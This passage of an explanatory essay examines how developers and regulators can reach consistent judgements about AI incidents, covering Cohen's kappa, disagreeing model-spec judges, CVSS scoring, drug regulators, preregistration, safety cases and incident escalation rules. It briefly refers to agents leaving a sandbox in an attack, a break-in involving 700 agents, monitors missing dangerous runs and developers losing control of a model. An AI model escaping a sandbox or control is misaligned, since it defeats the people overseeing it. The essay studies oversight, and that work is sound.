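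The EU AI Act takes the choice away from the developer. Under the Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. It can require the developer to provide access, including to source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

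This is the closest of the AI arrangements to an NTSB investigation in choice, scope and access. Its weakness is that alerts go to the AI Office and not to the public. The Act also has no equivalent of Annex 13's rule, so nothing in it requires the Commission to publish unresolved technical objections from a developer or a dissenting expert beside its own conclusions.

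## Do shared definitions and rules fixed in advance bring readings closer?

An independent reviewer still has to decide what counts as a "serious" incident or a "very low" risk. A company and an authority might disagree less if they defined such terms the same way and agreed beforehand on what each possible result would mean. Testing this requires measuring how often readers agree, and the simplest measure can be misleading.

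### How much agreement is more than luck?

Suppose the engineer and the inspector separately label the same 100 incident logs as "serious" or "minor", and give the same label to 80 of them. This agreement may be weaker than it looks, because two people who assigned labels at random would also match sometimes, and if both used "minor" for nearly everything, they would match most of the time.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then:

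**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)**

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The same 80% can produce very different values:

| | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "serious" | 40 | 5 |
| Both say "minor" | 40 | 75 |
| Only the engineer says "serious" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the inspector says "serious" | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
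| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced case, each of them calls half the logs serious. By chance, they would both say "serious" 25% of the time and both say "minor" another 25%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. In the lopsided case, each calls only 15 of the 100 logs serious. Chance agreement rises to 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, and kappa falls to 0.22. The low value reflects a real problem, since they agreed on only five of the 25 logs that either of them called serious.

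Neither number shows which mistakes a reader makes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an AI model checks 100 medical notes for a safety problem. It misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on the other 90. The model has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five. Dangerous AI runs are presumably rare too, so a regulator who hears that a monitor agrees with experts 90% of the time should ask how many of the dangerous runs it caught.

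### One text, several answers

OpenAI publishes a long specification of how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave the whole document to three AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses by OpenAI models complied with it. Anthropic's model flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, OpenAI's flagged 35.5% and Google's 36.5%.

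On average, two judges agreed on about 72% of the responses. Given how often the judges flagged responses, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. In one case, the model gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they had asked for, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's judge found this compliant because the curriculum contained no false statements. Anthropic's judge found that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be accurate. The document does not specify whether an omission can be inaccurate, so both judges could cite it in support.

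None of the judges was always the strictest. OpenAI's judge rejected an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, but Anthropic's judge accepted it. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for the differences by adjusting one judge's scores for harshness.

The test was harder than everyday use because the researchers wrote the requests to force a choice between two values. Disputes about real incidents also tend to concern hard cases, though, so the 0.42 may be a reasonable guide to them. Human experts can do worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgement the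 researchers used.

Computer security specialists have been trying to standardise such judgements for longer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack needs a victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four flaws each. One scoring question, called Scope, is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the faulty component's security boundary. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers analysed it. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. The next version of CVSS dropped the question.

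Some of the other disagreements could be resolved by checking the manual. For an attack hidden in a web page, 58% of participants said the victim had to do something. This matches the official examples, since the victim has to visit the page. But about 30% of participants had never read the documentation. Those who used it while scoring gave more correct answers, whereas years of experience made no measurable difference. Shared rules seem to help much more when people consult them during the task than when people only work in a field that has them.

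Participants' own ratings also changed over time. When 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity level. A developer's and a regulator's ratings may therefore differ no more than two ratings by the same analyst made months apart. The researchers had chosen questions they expected to cause trouble, so CVSS scores as a whole may be more consistent.

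A scoring system also lets people decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it. One participant chose an arbitrary answer to get the low score that seemed right. That person had nothing to gain, but a company could do the same with a flaw in its own product, and the form would still look complete.

Two different scores for the same flaw can both be correct. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit in an easy way or a difficult way. The organisation that registered it scored the attack with the worst impact, while others might combine the two. The choice of standard can matter even more. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS ratings with ratings from systems built for other purposes, including one that predicts how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and found agreement about as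 low as chance would produce (kappas of about zero). Attackers may ignore a severe flaw, so a company and an authority that each follow a respected standard can still rank the same flaws differently.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports closer agreement. Eight people from universities and industry rated threats to a system through which AI agents make payments. After working through two practice examples, they answered 21 questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its severity level from the answers. Pairs of raters reached the same level 92.3% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and a few broad levels can hide differences in the underlying answers. Still, practicing on shared examples takes little effort, and OpenAI and the European Commission could do it without giving up any of their views.

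### Cases that no definition fits

Some events are hard to classify even for the people who wrote the definitions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes problems that the database's editors keep meeting. One is deciding when an incident took place. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care.

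Counting is difficult for the same reason. The Dutch case could be one incident or thousands, one for each family. OpenAI could count the Hugging Face break-in as one incident while a regulator counted the 700 agents separately, even if both agreed on what each agent did. The editors record near-identical events as "variants" of one incident, which at least lets two people reach the same total.

Harm can also be spread across so many people that no single victim can be identified, as when a recommendation system shows election-fraud stories to the people most likely to believe them. Some facts are also lost. One of the database's classification schemes accounts for this by marking each entry "known" or "potential", so readers can separate what someone established from what someone inferred.

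Paeth and colleagues conclude that clearer definitions, examples and procedures have "reduced but not removed" the variation in how different people classify incidents. Some of the remaining variation comes from their different cultures and personal experience, which further revisions to the definitions and procedures are unlikely to change.

A definition can also increase agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that medical scoring guides may narrow as their authors drop items that reviewers can't label consistently. Their example is an AI system that writes up a doctor's consultation and omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the guide has no item for such instructions, every reviewer will pass the note, and their high agreement, as measured by kappa, will not make the patient any safer.

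### Two drug regulators that usually agree

The FDA and the EMA reached different decisions on rosiglitazone in 2010, but they usually agree. Kashoki and colleagues (2020), from the two agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016 and found that they agreed on approval 91% to 98% of the time. When the agencies disagreed, it was most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the company had given them different clinical data.

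Since 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States have written common guidelines on matters such as trial design and analysis. A company can also ask the FDA and the EMA for joint advice before it starts its main trials, and learn what evidence each will want. Disputes like the one over which rosiglitazone trials to trust are easier to settle at that stage, when nobody knows which answer will favour the drug.

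This agreement is encouraging, but the guidelines don't explain all of it. When most applications succeed, agencies will often agree by chance. Suppose each agency approves 90% of applications. Chance alone would then produce agreement on 82%, so 91% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.50, and 98% would mean 0.89. Companies also tend to abandon weak drugs before applying, which leaves the agencies with fewer hard cases. The agencies exchange views during their reviews, so their decisions aren't independent ratings. Nobody has a comparable set of drugs that the same agencies assessed without the guidelines.

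A better test would compare drugs developed with joint advice to drugs developed without it, though it would still be imperfect because companies choose when to ask for advice. For AI, the nearest equivalent to joint advice would be a meeting before an evaluation at which the developer and the AI Office agreed on what a pass would and would not show.

### Deciding before anyone knows the result

Researchers who preregister a study publish their main measure and method of analysis before they see the data. This can settle what a test found, because nobody can switch to a more favorable measure afterwards. In the trial of AI help for laboratory beginners, for example, the later estimate of a probable benefit could not replace the main result.

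The best-known evidence comes from large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 such trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after trials were required to register their plans. Other things changed in those years, including the quality of the treatments that new drugs were compared with, so registration may explain only part of the fall. Its effect also depends on somebody checking that trials follow their plans. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies they thought needed a correction.

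An AI evaluation has more to fix in advance than a drug trial does. In one audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, researchers used an AI judge to check suspected errors in notes written by three commercial systems. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want teams to lock the judge's exact version, instructions and scoring rules before testing begins.

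AI developers' safety frameworks also tie results to actions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Agreeing on such a rule early can settle what should be done before anyone knows whose product it will delay. People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the rule gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to argue that it has not.

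A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divided into claims with evidence for each. It rarely settles disputes about cause or severity, but it shows which claims or evidence people disagree about. METR could reject Anthropic's staff survey and still accept the company's conclusion because Anthropic had set out its reasoning this way.

A safety case fails if the people who write it already take its conclusion for granted. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

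### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and state beforehand what each expects. This works best for disputes about cause, where two explanations predict different results.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tried this approach on a famous finding about how people judge probability. After reading a description of a politically active woman called Linda, many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each category and worded the question clearly. Daniel Kahneman expected it to survive some of Hertwig's proposed wordings. They ran three experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

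The two men still interpreted the results differently, and the article prints a separate comment from each. But the exercise narrowed their dispute to particular wordings and features of the questionnaire. They advise each side in such a dispute to say in advance which results would change its mind. They also advise both sides to expect an inconclusive first study, because the loser will usually think of a new objection, and to allow each side one more experiment for that reason.

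Before a rerun of the July attack with clearer instructions, OpenAI and a sceptical authority could each write down what share of agents they expect to leave the sandbox. If OpenAI is right that the attack was an outlier, hardly any agents should leave.

The approach is much weaker when the disputed event is far in the future. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

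### When the company can rewrite the rule

A rule fixed in advance is of little use if one side can change it when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied required safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

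One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Another was that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Some models came close to a threshold, and the available tests could not show whether they had crossed it.

The criticism that the old rule was ambiguous is fair and matches the experience with CVSS and OpenAI's specification, but it supports writing clearer thresholds more than weakening the response when a model crosses one. The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But competitors already existed in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that the company could change its decision threshold.

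Anthropic did make the change openly, and under the new policy it publishes regular risk reports, which give critics more to examine than a threshold alone did. Announcing an exception beforehand is better still, because readers at least know when the rule may stop applying. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

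Companies could borrow a remedy from preregistration and still be free to revise their policies. A researcher who changes a preregistered plan can't erase the earlier version, so readers can compare the two. Anthropic could similarly state, for each new model, what its earlier policy would have required. Readers could then distinguish a change in the model from a change in the policy.

### Common forms and escalation rules for AI incidents

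Governments are still agreeing on a form for reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that published proposals for reporting systems have different and even conflicting aims. The most widely backed attempt at a common framework comes from the OECD. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible reporting items from four existing systems and kept 29.

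Only seven reporting fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and its developer are all optional. Two authorities could therefore receive reports of the same event, each with every mandatory field filled in, and be unable to tell that the reports match.

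The form would still make some disagreements easier to see. A company and an affected user would choose a severity from the same list, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", and each would have to state their relation to the incident. Anyone could then check whether companies tend to choose milder labels than users. The framework is non-binding and contains no guidance on what to do after an incident. Perset and colleagues expect countries to apply it differently and ask authorities to test it in practice.

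Deciding which reports need urgent attention requires a further rule. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded.

Their criteria are meant to fill gaps in existing laws, most of which apply only after harm is confirmed and consider one event at a time. Some events would trigger escalation immediately, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over it. The precedent is the rule that countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Small incidents with the same root cause would count together. For ongoing harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, they suggest tracking the rate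 and escalating when it rises above an agreed baseline. They acknowledge that nobody yet has enough comparable data to set that baseline.

Their own results show how much judgement the scale still requires. They report escalating both a wave of sexualised deepfakes and a pattern of psychological harm to chatbot users because of each one's combined severity across categories. They also report that neither reached the required level in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, and that the scale has no method for adding categories together. A second assessor who followed the scale strictly might have escalated neither.

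A clear rule can also produce a result that many people would reject. One discarded case concerned an allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and that the company had not told the authorities. The criteria require AI to have helped cause the harm, and here it was only a possible means of detecting it. Two assessors could easily agree that the rule excludes such cases but disagree about whether it should.

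Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might have judged them differently. They propose exercises with several kinds of participant. If staff from developers and authorities separately classified the same files using wording fixed beforehand, the kappa between them would measure how consistently people who didn't write the criteria apply them.
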